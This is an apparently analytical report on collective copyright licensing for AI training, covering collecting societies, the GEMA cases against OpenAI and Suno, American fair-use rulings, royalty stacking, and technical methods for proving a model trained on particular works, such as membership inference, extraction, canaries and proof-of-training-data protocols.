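Norway's National Library put most twentieth-century Norwegian books online for readers in Norway under an extended licence from Kopinor, which represents authors and publishers. The library pays a fee per page and removes books whose rights holders object. Finding every author or their heirs would have cost far more than the licence.

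The EU's 2019 copyright directive allows any member state to adopt extended licensing schemes in well-defined areas where asking each owner is impractical. The society must be representative, owners must be able to opt out easily at any time, and publicity must begin a reasonable time before anyone uses the works. The publicity rule addresses the fault that the Court of Justice found in France's scheme for out-of-print books, though it does not require anyone to contact each author. Extended licensing is still an opt-out system, but owners who stay silent earn money, which they do not under the exception for text and data mining.

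### Trouble inside the societies

Collecting societies hold large sums for people who don't monitor the money, which tempts some others to divert it. In 2017 Spanish police arrested 18 people over a scheme at the society SGAE. Members had registered slightly altered versions of old works, and television channels played them in the middle of the night, often barely audibly, to generate royalties. The international confederation of societies expelled SGAE for a year in 2019.

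The MLC has a less obvious conflict of interest. The law requires it to eventually distribute unclaimed royalties among known owners according to their market share, and the MLC plans to start in 2027. The largest publishers will receive the most, and publishers hold ten of the 14 voting seats on the board that oversees the search for the rightful owners. Royalties owed to an independent songwriter who never registered may go to Sony or Universal.

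Licensees also have complaints. In comments to the Copyright Office, DIMA argued that The MLC should act as a neutral administrator and needs more oversight. The Trichordist, an artists' rights blog, attacks The MLC in *2026 Music Predictions* for investing unmatched royalties as a pool. The Copyright Office must review The MLC periodically, and its first review took from January 2024 to June 2026. According to Music Business Worldwide's *US Register of Copyrights continues The MLC’s designation*, the Office called the licence "a great success" and kept The MLC in place, but recommended better disclosure of match rates and investments.

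### Why music licensing took hold

Music suits this system partly because plays are easy for the societies to count. Each play of a song is a single event with a time and a title, and streaming services already log it. The users are also easy to identify, because concert halls, radio stations and music apps have to be visible to the public to attract customers.

Neither advantage would have helped much without settled law. In 1847 the composer Ernest Bourget refused to pay his bill at a Paris café whose orchestra was playing his music, and the courts took his side. The dispute led to the founding of SACEM, the first modern collecting society. American restaurants argued that background music was free because diners paid only for food, until the Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1917. From then on, a venue had to buy a licence or stop playing protected music.

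Users could still resist the price. When ASCAP demanded much higher fees from American radio, the broadcasters founded BMI as a rival and, for most of 1941, played almost no ASCAP songs. They played folk tunes, old songs out of copyright and BMI's new catalogue instead. ASCAP had the best catalogue in the country, but radio managed without it for long enough that ASCAP accepted far less than it had asked for.

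Stand-up comedians have recently tried to build a similar system without that legal history. Two new collectives wanted services to license the words of comedy routines separately from the recordings, and comedians sought nearly $130 million from Pandora. According to King & Spalding, the law firm that defended Pandora, a court-appointed special master concluded that Pandora should win on three defences, including that the comedians had implicitly licensed the use. The industry had offered routines to the public for decades without a separate licence for the words, and that custom counted against the comedians' late demand for payment.

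## Can collective licensing work for AI training?

A café owner buys a music licence because the law forbids playing protected songs without one. Collecting societies that want to license AI training need a similar legal requirement, since few developers will pay for a use that is already legal. Courts have not settled whether training without a licence is legal. A German court has twice ruled for the music society GEMA, while American judges have mostly sided with developers of generative AI. The societies already offer licences, but their known customers are small music companies, and no frontier language-model developer appears to have signed one.

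### GEMA's two wins in Munich

GEMA sued OpenAI in November 2024 because ChatGPT could recite song lyrics without looking them up. A year later, Munich Regional Court I found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised lyrics by nine German authors. Stokholm (2026), in *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*, explains that the court treated the models' parameters as a copy of the lyrics, even though they store the words only as probability values. The court held that the exception for text and data mining did not protect OpenAI, because it covers temporary copies for analysis, not lasting copies in a finished model. The court also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers.

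OpenAI has appealed. If the reasoning is upheld, a developer in Germany will need a licence for any work its model has memorised, even if the owner never opted out, because the exception will not apply.

The second case concerned Suno, an American company whose software generates songs. Suno accepted that it had trained on six songs that GEMA named, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", as part of a dataset of millions of complete recordings. It had copied them from YouTube by bypassing a technical measure that hides the address of each file. GEMA's staff and lawyers typed each song's lyrics, title and style into the software, between 4 and 176 times per song, and obtained recordings with much the same melody, harmony and rhythm. On 31 July 2026 the same court ruled largely for GEMA.

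Suno had trained its models in the United States, and the judges ruled on that training too. A German law on collecting societies lets a society bring all its claims against one infringer before a single court. According to *GEMA v Suno* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Bristows, the judges read this as a privilege that publishers and record labels do not share. The judges applied American copyright law themselves, without an expert witness. They found that Suno had broken American law, rather than extending European copyright to Texas or California as the EU's AI Act arguably tries to do.

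American copyright law permits unlicensed copying that counts as fair use, which judges assess by four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026) reports that the Munich judges decided all four against Suno. They found that Suno's recordings resembled the originals too closely to count as new works, and that bypassing YouTube's protection suggested bad faith. The songs were creative works rather than collections of facts, and Suno had copied them whole and made them accessible to the public through its outputs. The judges cited YouTube tutorials on making cover versions of well-known songs with Suno as evidence that the outputs could replace the originals.

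Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Suno to stop copying the six songs for training in the United States and to stop storing them in models on German servers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Suno can appeal, and an American court might refuse to enforce a German fine for copying in America. The judges also rejected the idea that a company settles its copyright liability by meeting the AI Act's transparency and copyright-policy duties.

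The case also shows how much paperwork a collective licence can require. GEMA maintains that its general contracts with members already give it the rights for generative AI, including the power to opt out on their behalf. To avoid doubt, it still collected supplementary agreements for the six songs from September 2024 to October 2025. A dead composer's daughter and former manager signed for him, and one co-writer of two of the songs never signed. GEMA would face the same doubts across millions of songs if a licensee questioned its contracts.

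GEMA's opt-out also has a weakness. GEMA declares it in the legal notice of its own website, but Suno copied the songs from YouTube, and a program that visited only YouTube would never have seen the notice. A developer could argue that such an opt-out fails the Hamburg appeal court's test, which requires that software can find an opt-out and apply it reliably.

### Fair use in American courts

Two federal judges in California decided the first major cases on books and language models in June 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. Both found the training to be fair use. The judge in the Meta case did so because the authors had not shown harm to their market, and warned that such copying will often be illegal. JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA-protected music* reports that the Munich judges distinguished these decisions from the Suno case because the American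 courts had relied largely on the models not reproducing the books for users, whereas Suno's software returned close copies in response to simple prompts.

This distinction gives developers a cheaper alternative to a licence. A company that trains on everything and then blocks outputs resembling the originals has a good argument under the two California decisions. An output filter would not be enough under the Munich rulings, because the memorised copy inside the model is itself an infringement. But a collecting society still has to prove that the model memorised a song, and it can usually do so only by getting the model to reproduce it. A famous song that appears thousands of times in the training data is much easier to extract than an obscure one, so a developer may conclude that it needs a licence only for famous songs.

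On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters against Ross Intelligence, an AI startup that has since closed. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each judgment. Ross had used material derived from the headnotes to develop an AI search tool for lawyers. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the decision the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

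The judges stressed that Ross was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expect the pending AI suits to test the ruling's reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, expects the ruling to count against generative AI companies too. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court for protecting the headnotes at all. Under the merger doctrine, copyright does not cover wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea, and a headnote may just restate the law.

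Ross built a rival to the product whose contents it used. A music generator that competes with the songs it trained on is in a similar position, so music societies have a stronger case in America than most authors do. A general-purpose chatbot competes much less directly with any one novel or newspaper article, though it may compete with all of them together.

American judges also disagree about whether a licensing market can create a duty to buy a licence. Fair use depends partly on harm to the owner's market, so owners argue that unlicensed training costs them the fees that developers would otherwise pay. The trial judge in the Ross case accepted a version of this argument, and the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit lists harm to Thomson Reuters's data-licensing opportunities among the judge's reasons. Both California judges rejected the argument as circular, because owners lose licence fees only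 if developers need a licence, which is the question the court has to answer.

The disagreement gives frontier developers a reason to avoid collective licences even at a low price. If courts accept that a market in training licences counts, each licence a large developer buys will help prove that the market exists. A developer can reduce this risk by signing individual deals for things it could not lawfully take anyway, such as a closed archive, a live news feed or better-quality files. Payments to settle old claims, such as Anthropic's over pirated books, do not commit a developer to buying licences for later training.

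### Music licences for AI companies

GEMA introduced its licence for generative AI in September 2024, before it had sued anyone over training. Under the terms set out in GEMA's *Two components*, a provider pays 30% of the net income from its model or system, including subscriptions and any other revenue from the output. A provider that earns little or nothing pays a minimum fee based on how much output the system produces. The licence covers pretraining and fine-tuning and applies to every provider that offers a service on the German market, wherever the training took place.

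Under the second component, songwriters should also receive a share of the income when a streaming platform or a supplier of background music uses a generated song. That share should be at least equal to what a human-made song would have earned. The society had already rejected the simpler option of a single payment for training data. In CISAC's *AI and music* (2024), GEMA argues that a lump sum would fall far short, given the revenue the systems can generate.

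GEMA acknowledges that its licence "is not yet established on the market". Suno did not respond to repeated requests to license the songs, according to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*. GEMA thinks many providers cite unresolved legal questions to operate for as long as possible without paying. GEMA is probably right, and this strategy is rational while courts disagree.

Sweden's STIM launched a collective licence in September 2025. Licensees pay fees and a share of revenue, and must use outside software that traces AI-generated music back to the human works behind it. The first customer was Songfox, a Stockholm startup that lets people generate songs. The tracing requirement is ambitious. Training spreads each song's influence across a model's parameters, so the software can only estimate how much one song contributed.

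GEMA's other product, PLAI, avoids most of the legal argument. Launched in July 2026, it is a dataset of about 178,000 sound files in more than 60 genres, sold with the rights in the songs and the recordings. GEMA offers it to companies whose tools help musicians and whose output does not compete with the music in the dataset. Its first customer, Klangio, makes software that turns recordings into sheet music. Klangio gets clean files, descriptions of each track and certainty about the rights, which are worth paying for even if a court decides that training requires no payment.

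| Offer | What the customer gets | First known customer |
|---|---|---|
| GEMA's generative AI licence | Rights in GEMA's songs for training and output | None named |
| STIM's AI licence | Rights in STIM's songs for training and output | Songfox |
| PLAI | Files and rights for tools that do not compete with the music | Klangio |

The largest music generators have instead made deals directly with record companies. Suno settled with Warner Music and signed a licence with it in November 2025, and Udio reached a deal with Universal. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians sued both record companies, alleging that the musicians who play on the recordings are neither paid under the deals nor informed about them. A collecting society at least publishes its rules for distributing money, so its members would have some idea of what they were owed.

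### Licences for text and websites

Frontier language models need text far more than music, but collecting societies have sold less AI licensing for text. The equivalents of GEMA for text and images are reproduction rights organisations, which traditionally license photocopying and whose international federation is IFRRO (2026). Most of their early AI licences cover use inside a company. In 2024 the American Copyright Clearance Center added AI rights to the annual licence that businesses buy, so that an employee of a drug company can put a journal article into an internal AI system. In 2025 Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency announced that it was developing a licence for training generative models. Licences for internal use sell because businesses were already buying the underlying licence for other reasons, whereas AI laboratories have no photocopying licence to which training rights could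 be added.

Developers of leading language models buy text through individual contracts, such as OpenAI's with News Corp, Axel Springer and the Financial Times. These contracts favour publishers that can offer a large archive or a stream of fresh news. Novelists and local papers have little to gain from negotiating alone, so a collective licence would help them most.

The RSL Collective, a non-profit that launched in September 2025, aims to license websites collectively, as ASCAP does for songs. Publishers join for free and state their terms in a machine-readable format called Really Simple Licensing. They can ask for a fee each time a crawler fetches a page or each time a model uses the page in an answer. Reddit, Yahoo and Medium were among its first supporters, but no AI developer had agreed to pay when it launched. Developers have little reason to pay if they can lawfully crawl the same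 pages for free.

Publishers may have a better claim to payment for live answers, in which a chatbot fetches news articles and rewrites them for a user, than for training. Szpunar's opinion in *Like Company v Google* mostly concerns such answers. According to the press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, a chatbot may freely relay the facts in an article. The provider infringes the publisher's right if the chatbot gets round a paywall, or if its answer recognisably reuses so much of the article's wording that the reader no longer needs the original. The provider is liable if such use is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible measures to prevent it. If the judges agree, developers will have a reason to buy licences for answers even though training remains free for works whose owners have not opted out.

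A market in licences for live answers would be of limited use to a regulator concerned with training runs. These licences cover what a finished model reads, so even after years they would give the regulator no information about how the developer trained the model.

### Licences that the law imposes

If voluntary licences do not sell, a government can impose a compulsory (or statutory) licence, as the United States has done for songs on streaming services.

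In December 2025 a committee of the Indian government proposed letting AI developers train on any work they had lawful access to, with no opt-out for owners. A single government-designated body would collect royalties from developers that sold their models and pass the money on to owners. A government-appointed panel would set the rate as a share of revenue. Nasscom, which represents Indian technology companies, dissented and asked for a data-mining exception with an opt-out instead. The proposal was a working paper for public comment and had no legal force, and India would have to amend its copyright law to adopt it.

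Spain proposed a milder version in a draft decree in November 2024. It would have let collecting societies issue extended licences for training general-purpose models, covering the works of non-members unless they opted out. Creators' organisations objected that this would make it easy for AI companies to use their work by default, and the culture ministry withdrew the decree in January 2025. The Norwegian library scheme used the same legal device with little trouble, but authors there were consenting to a public library putting old books online, whereas Spanish creators feared that they would be helping to build their own competitors.

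Some economists prefer the Indian approach. A 2025 analysis for the European Parliament used a formal model of social welfare to compare a free exception, an exception with an opt-out, a licensing market and a statutory licence. Wolters Kluwer's *European Parliament Study Recommends Statutory Licensing as the Optimal Copyright Framework* reports that it favoured the statutory licence, with systematic disclosure duties and exemptions for scientific research. Relying on voluntary licences risks "high clearance costs and too little available training data", according to the study, as quoted by PYMNTS. The study rates an exception with opt-outs and no payment, which is roughly the EU's present rule for commercial training, as the worst option because the opt-outs shrink the existing stock of data and nothing pays for new work.

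The welfare argument assumes that more training on more data is good for society, as long as creators keep producing. A government that wanted to slow frontier development would assume the opposite and see it as an advantage that the opt-out reduces the supply of data.

European law might also limit how far a compulsory scheme can go. In November 2026 Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the EU on a Belgian law about payment for press articles, music and video online. The case does not involve AI training, but the advice bears on any law that makes online companies pay. According to the Court's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), he accepts in principle that authors and performers may have a right to payment that they exercise only through collecting societies, as long as they can still allow a use free of charge.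 Press publishers must also be able to refuse, and neither side may be forced to conclude a contract, so an Indian-style licence that no owner can refuse would be hard to reconcile with his advice.

A compulsory licence would remove copyright owners' power to withhold data, which is the only thing in copyright that could delay a training run. The government would gain some power instead, because it would write the terms. It could set a higher rate for the largest models or require developers to describe their datasets. None of these schemes was designed to govern AI development, but a regulator could add such a condition to a public licence much more easily than to a private contract between GEMA and OpenAI.

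### Three royalties on one chatbot

A percentage that suits a music generator becomes unworkable when a general-purpose developer needs many licences at once. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a quarter from a chatbot that writes code, drafts letters, answers questions and occasionally produces song lyrics. GEMA's rate is 30% of "net income", which counts subscriptions and other revenue rather than profit. The developer would therefore owe GEMA $3 billion a quarter, and making a loss would not reduce that to the minimum fee.

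The developer first licenses songs, and then a society for books and a society for news each ask for the same rate. The second column of figures uses 15.3%, the headline rate that American streaming services paid for songs in 2026.

| Repertoires licensed | Quarterly cost at 30% each | Quarterly cost at 15.3% each |
|---|---|---|
| Songs | $3.00 billion | $1.53 billion |
| Songs and books | $6.00 billion | $3.06 billion |
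| Songs, books and news | $9.00 billion | $4.59 billion |

At 30%, adding photographs as a fourth repertoire would raise the bill to $12 billion, more than the developer's entire revenue. This problem, called royalty stacking, can arise even if each society's demand looks reasonable on its own. It could get worse if societies in different countries each claimed a share of worldwide revenue rather than of sales in their own territories.

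No developer would agree to these figures, and GEMA designed its rate for music generators, which sell only music, not for such a company. For a chatbot, a collecting society would have to accept a percentage of only the revenue that depends on its works, which can be measured in several ways. If 1% of the chatbot's use involved songs, 30% of the corresponding revenue would be $30 million a quarter.

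The figure is much smaller if royalties are divided by share of training data. Suppose the developer trained on two million song lyrics of about 400 tokens each, or 800 million tokens in total. That is 0.008% of a 10-trillion-token dataset, and 0.008% of a $3 billion royalty pool is $240,000. So the songwriters' quarterly income could be $3 billion, $30 million or $240,000 at the same 30% rate, depending on what the parties count.

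The songwriters could object that lyrics matter more than their length suggests, since a model trained without any would write poor ones. The developer could answer that the lyrics to a few thousand songs would have been enough. Streaming services log each play, but a model does not record which works contributed to an answer, so there is no similar log to settle the dispute.

American streaming law limits stacking by making the performance societies and The MLC share the same 15.3%. A government could do the same for AI by setting one pool, perhaps 10% of revenue, and leaving the societies to divide it. The developer in the example would pay $1 billion a quarter no matter how many repertoires joined. But separate societies cannot impose a cap on each other, so it would have to come from a law or a court that could bind them all.

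### What a licensee has to report

A licence's reporting duties could matter more to a regulator than its price. A streaming service has to report every play to The MLC, and an auditor can inspect its books. GEMA's published terms for AI companies cover payment but not reporting or audits. An actual contract would presumably require some reporting, since GEMA cannot calculate its 30% share without knowing the licensee's revenue.

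What a society needs to know depends on how it charges:

| Basis of payment | What the society has to know |
|---|---|
| Share of revenue | Sales of the service |
| Minimum fee by output | How much the system produces |
| Sale of a dataset | Who the buyer is, what it wants and when |
| Share based on each work's influence | Which works the developer trained on |

Revenue and output figures measure how widely people use a model, which a regulator can usually learn more easily from the developer. Both figures also become available only after the developer has released the model. GEMA's licence covers services on the German market, so there would be no reports on a model that a developer kept for its own researchers.

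A company that sells datasets learns more about its customers, and learns it earlier. GEMA selects PLAI's files to suit each customer's needs, so before training starts it knows roughly what the customer intends to build. A vendor of scientific texts or specialised code would learn more interesting things this way. Hausenloy and colleagues recommended this kind of customer check to governments, and a collective licence would add little except a single vendor to ask instead of many.

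Paying by influence would produce the fullest record of the training data, because someone would have to list the works before estimating their effect. STIM's tracing requirement is a step towards this. But a blanket licence exists partly so that the user does not have to account for each work. A society can instead charge a flat percentage and divide the money according to radio plays and streams, much as societies already estimate which songs bars have played. This is cheaper, and many members would not care how the society calculated their share.

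A court can order disclosure where no licence exists, but the order may be narrow, as in the Suno judgment. Suno must list the number and extent of its infringing acts and the resulting sales for four of the six songs, which will help GEMA calculate damages. The list need not cover the other recordings in the dataset, the models Suno is training now or the amount of computation it uses. SKW Schwarz reads the judgment as awarding damages for the American training too, but where the operative part, which contains the court's orders, sets the period for damages, it specifies only the storage in Germany and the outputs.

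Even good reports would not automatically reach a regulator. In the Belgian case, Szpunar accepted that a state may require online services to give publishers the information they need to work out a fee. The services need not provide more, and the publishers must keep the information confidential. The AI Office can already demand far more detailed documents directly from the developer. A society's records would mainly help the Office check the developer's answer, for example by showing that the developer had paid for a dataset missing from its documentation.

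### A society wants more paid use

GEMA says on its page about the lawsuits that it does not want to keep its members' works out of AI systems, and wants developers to pay for a licence. Its members pay it to obtain such licences. A society that receives 30% of a developer's income earns more when the developer releases a more popular model, and one that charges by output earns more when the model produces more. Once GEMA had licensed a frontier developer, a pause in training would cost its members money.

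Before the contract is signed, however, the society benefits if a court can keep a product off the market, because its threat to sue is then stronger. The Munich judgment lets GEMA block the versions of Suno's model that memorised its songs. GEMA can also enforce the ban on the copying in the United States before any appeal is decided, if it deposits €150,000 as security. A safety regulator might want a similar power to tell a company in another country what it may not train on.

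However, the order covers six songs, and Suno could comply by leaving them out of its next dataset and withdrawing the old versions from Germany, then still train a larger model on the rest of its music. If GEMA extended the ban to its whole catalogue, Suno would have a strong reason to buy a licence, which is what GEMA wanted from the lawsuit. A society could refuse a licence for longer if its members cared more about stopping AI than about being paid, as many of the Spanish creators seemed to. But the Spanish creators were resisting a licence that would have covered them by default, and creators who feel that way are more likely to withdraw their rights from a society than to ask it to negotiate.

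German law requires collecting societies such as GEMA to license their rights on reasonable terms to anyone who asks, as ASCAP must in the United States. GEMA could therefore demand a higher fee from a frontier laboratory, subject to review of its tariffs, but it could not refuse the laboratory on the grounds that its models were dangerous.

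## Can anyone prove that data was used without permission?

An outsider with access only to a finished model can sometimes show that it has memorised a famous book. Showing that the model trained on a particular newspaper article is much harder, and no published method does this reliably. The strongest evidence of unauthorised copying so far has come from developers' own files, which authors obtained by suing.

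Proof that a developer used a text also doesn't prove that it lacked permission. The developer may have bought the text from a licensed vendor, or copied it lawfully before the owner opted out. Someone still has to find out where the copy came from and what terms applied when the developer obtained it.

### Testing whether a model has seen a text

Membership inference means testing whether a text was in a model's training set. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and training on a text raises the probabilities of the tokens in it. If a text's tokens have unusually high probabilities, the model may have trained on that text. The tester needs these probabilities, which are available for models with public weights and through some programming interfaces, but not in an ordinary chatbot window.

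A model can predict some texts well, such as legal boilerplate, without having trained on them. Better tests therefore compare the model with a reference model that is as similar as possible but was not trained on the text.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, created almost ideal conditions for such a test. They re-ran a 50-billion-token stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to include in the training data. The institute's own run, on otherwise identical data in the same order, served as the reference.

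When the model saw an inserted document only once, that document gained more probability than its partner in 85% of pairs. But the gain was small compared with the variation between documents. When the team set the test to flag 1% of unused documents by mistake, the test caught only 3.8% of the used ones. Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised this to 8.8%. Without a reference model, the tests did little better than guessing.

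The test detects text much more reliably when the training data repeats it. It caught 79% of scientific papers that the team had inserted eight times, although that figure is based on only about 100 pairs. A bestseller that thousands of websites quote is therefore much easier to detect than a regional newspaper's river investigation.

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tests one of the strongest known methods for detecting whether a document was in a model's training data, using models of up to a billion parameters. The method worked, but in practical settings it scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Frontier models are far larger. They may memorise more, but each document is also a smaller share of their training data, so the method could do better or worse on them.

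### A million unused works

A test that wrongly flags only 1% of unused works can still produce mostly false accusations when applied to a large catalogue. Suppose a collecting society tests a million works that a developer never used and 2,000 that it did. The test will wrongly flag 10,000 works and correctly flag at most 2,000.

| Test | Used works flagged | Unused works flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
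|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every used work, 1% false alarms | 2,000 | 10,000 | 17% |
| Plain test by Banaei and colleagues, 1% false alarms | 76 | 10,000 | 0.8% |
| Their refined test, 0.1% false alarms | 59 | 1,000 | 5.6% |

The last two rows use detection rates that the team measured with the ideal reference model, which no outsider would have.

The same test is more informative when there is good reason to suspect that a work was used. Banaei and colleagues calculate that if half of the works tested had been used in training, 79% of the plain test's flags would be correct. An author who knows that a developer downloaded a particular pirate library therefore learns more from a positive result than one who tests a novel on a hunch.

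### Whether membership inference can ever be proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that stronger tests would not solve the problem. To convince a judge, an author has to show that the model would be unlikely to produce the same test score if it had not trained on the text. Measuring that would mean retraining the model without the text, probably many times. Nobody outside the company knows the full dataset and training method, and nobody could afford the repeated runs.

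Researchers have looked for substitutes, and Zhang's team objects to each of them. One is to compare the article with articles published after the developer stopped collecting data. But later articles mention later events, so the model may predict them less well for that reason alone. Articles from the weeks just before and after the cutoff are more alike, but comparing them doesn't help with older work, and the developer may have last collected data from that site long before the cutoff.

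Another substitute is to compare the published text with unpublished drafts. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model that was not trained on her novels would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version, because the web is full of reviews, fan fiction and encyclopaedia entries about Harry Potter.

An owner with many works can test them together. In the OLMo experiment, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, using a test that would wrongly flag 5% of unused collections. The test needed 14 pairs when it used a reference model trained separately to the same recipe, and 87 when it used the published model from before the training stage.

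This answers the complaint that the signal is too faint, but not the complaint about comparisons. The researchers could compare against matched documents they had deliberately held back, while a newspaper has usually published everything it has. They also found that training on some scientific papers made others that they never inserted more predictable to the model, and that this effect was larger than the effect of inserting a paper. A newspaper that compared its articles with the wrong material could mistake training on its competitors for training on its own archive.

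*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) adds that a positive score does not show whether a model trained on the exact text or on a near copy. The difference matters if the copy was a licensed reprint, because the developer may then have had permission. Otherwise the owner may not care, since a model that trained on a reprint still trained on the owner's words.

A developer could also defeat the test on purpose. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) found that paraphrasing the training data disrupts the signal while preserving the text's meaning and the model's performance. Developers already use models to write training text, so they have the tools to do this.

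A regulator might find membership inference easier to use than an author would, because it could order the developer to supply earlier versions of the model or train a reference model. But a regulator with that much power could ask to search the dataset instead, so membership inference is more useful as a reason to request that search.

### Passages that a model can recite

Extraction avoids the comparison problem. If a model can reproduce several pages of a novel word for word, chance is not a plausible explanation. Anyone who can prompt the model can attempt extraction. Zhang's team lists rules of thumb for a convincing result: the passage should be distinctive and at least two or three sentences long, and the prompt should be too short to have supplied it.

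*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports tests on four commercial models. The best attempt recovered 95.8% of one book, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also reproduced almost all of two books still in copyright. But most attempts on the 11 copyrighted books tested recovered 10% or less.

A long match is therefore strong evidence that a model was trained on a work, but a failure to extract one is almost no evidence that it wasn't. The model may have learned from the book without memorising it, or the developer may block outputs that resemble known works. The method is also more likely to succeed with famous works, such as the songs in GEMA's German cases. Extraction does not show which copy the developer used, which could have been a purchased e-book or a pirated file.

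Weaker resemblances prove much less. Some authors sued OpenAI partly because ChatGPT could summarise their books, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a model could have learned the plots from Wikipedia.

### Strings planted in advance

An owner who plans ahead can make the comparison fair by planting a canary, a random string that has no meaning and appears nowhere else. For example, a newspaper's software could generate a random nine-digit number for each article and hide it in the page's code, where crawlers will collect it but readers will not see it.

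Later the newspaper measures how predictable the real number is to the model, compared with other numbers the software could have chosen. If the model never trained on the article, the real number is equally likely to have any rank. So if the newspaper compares N possible numbers and accepts any rank in the top k as proof, the chance of a false accusation is at most k/N. If there are a million possible numbers and the real one must rank first, the chance is one in a million. Testing a million unused articles would then produce about one false accusation instead of 10,000.

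The calculation holds only if the canary was chosen truly at random and did not influence anything else in the training data. The owner also needs the model's probabilities, or help from someone who has them. A canary cannot help with data that crawlers collected before the owner planted it.

The main weakness is that the model may not memorise the string. For *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus, Shilov and colleagues planted invented sentences in books and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. Detection of long sequences repeated many times scored 0.75 on the scale from 0.5 to 1. But developers routinely delete repeated text, which removes such traps. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes planting slightly different versions of each trap, which ordinary deduplication would miss, but notes that an informed developer could still target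 and remove them.

Newer designs reportedly perform better. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports a score of 0.892 for one kind of hidden canary over 36,000 simulated trials, but the canary has not yet been tested on real models.

Owners could also watermark text by slightly favouring certain words according to a secret pattern, which a model trained on the text may pick up. Zhang's team reports that it can detect the pattern when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark. No single publisher supplies 5% of a frontier model's pretraining data, so watermarking is more realistic for a small post-training dataset, because its seller could watermark all of it.

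### A developer who commits to its dataset

The tests described so far examine a model from outside. In a proof-of-training-data protocol, the developer instead helps create the evidence during training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* defines the task, in which a "prover" trains a model and must convince a "verifier" that the stated data produced it.

The developer first computes a hash of the ordered dataset, a short code that changes if even one character of the data changes. Depositing the hash with the verifier commits the developer to that dataset without revealing it. During the run, the developer saves checkpoints, or copies of the model's parameters, at regular intervals, as developers already do in case a machine fails. Afterwards the verifier picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next, and checks whether the result matches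 the saved one.

Suppose a training run has 10,000 intervals and the developer has lied about the data in 100 of them. A verifier who repeats 300 intervals at random has about a 95% chance of including at least one of those 100, using 3% of the original run's compute. If the developer has lied about only one interval, the chance falls to 3%. The protocol is much better at exposing a large undeclared source, such as a pirate library, than a small dataset on a dangerous subject.

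*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) also suggests a less computationally demanding check, which relies on models briefly overfitting to the data they were just trained on. This effect faded quickly in the OLMo experiment. 68% of its peak remained 1,000 to 2,000 training updates after a document appeared, but only 19% remained after 12,000 to 16,000. A verifier with checkpoints from the run has a much stronger signal than an outsider with only the finished model.

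A mismatch would not always mean fraud, since hardware can produce slightly different results from the same calculation, and verifiers have to allow some tolerance. Cheats might exploit this by forging a log in which permitted data appears to produce the same model. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that a verifier could easily detect existing forgery methods, because the substituted data did not reproduce the training steps closely enough.

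The protocol is still a set of heuristics with no mathematical guarantee. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists its limitations. The protocol does not work when the developer cannot know the data before training, as in reinforcement learning, which is now a large part of post-training. The verifier also has to see the data, the parameters and the code. Proving that a developer did *not* use a dataset remains unsolved. For instance, a developer could secretly train on pirated books and start the official log from the resulting model. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a statistical check that the starting parameters are random, but the verifier would need to decrypt the parameters to run the protocol.

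Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove the result of a calculation without revealing the inputs, might remove the need for disclosure. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a design in which the developer commits to its data and parameters and proves that the data produced the parameters. Auditors can then query the hidden dataset. These systems are prototypes. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), for example, proves each training step only for the small subset of parameters that fine-tuning changes.

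### What a lawsuit brought out

In American civil cases, each side must give the other relevant documents, a process called discovery. Three authors who sued Anthropic in August 2024 got far better evidence this way than any test of Claude could have given them. According to the court's June 2025 ruling, Anthropic downloaded about 196,000 pirated books in early 2021, at least five million copies from the pirate library LibGen in June 2021, and at least two million more from another pirate library in July 2022. It later bought millions of printed books and scanned them.

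In Bartz v. Anthropic, the judge held that training on the authors' books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. The authors therefore did not have to prove which books had influenced Claude, because the downloads were enough. File lists from the pirate libraries also showed whose books Anthropic had taken. In September 2025, with a trial approaching, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works.

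The case shows that a developer's records can prove data was used without permission when statistical evidence cannot, and that the resulting payment can be large. It had less effect on training. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but not to retrain or withdraw any model, and the settlement came more than four years after the first download.

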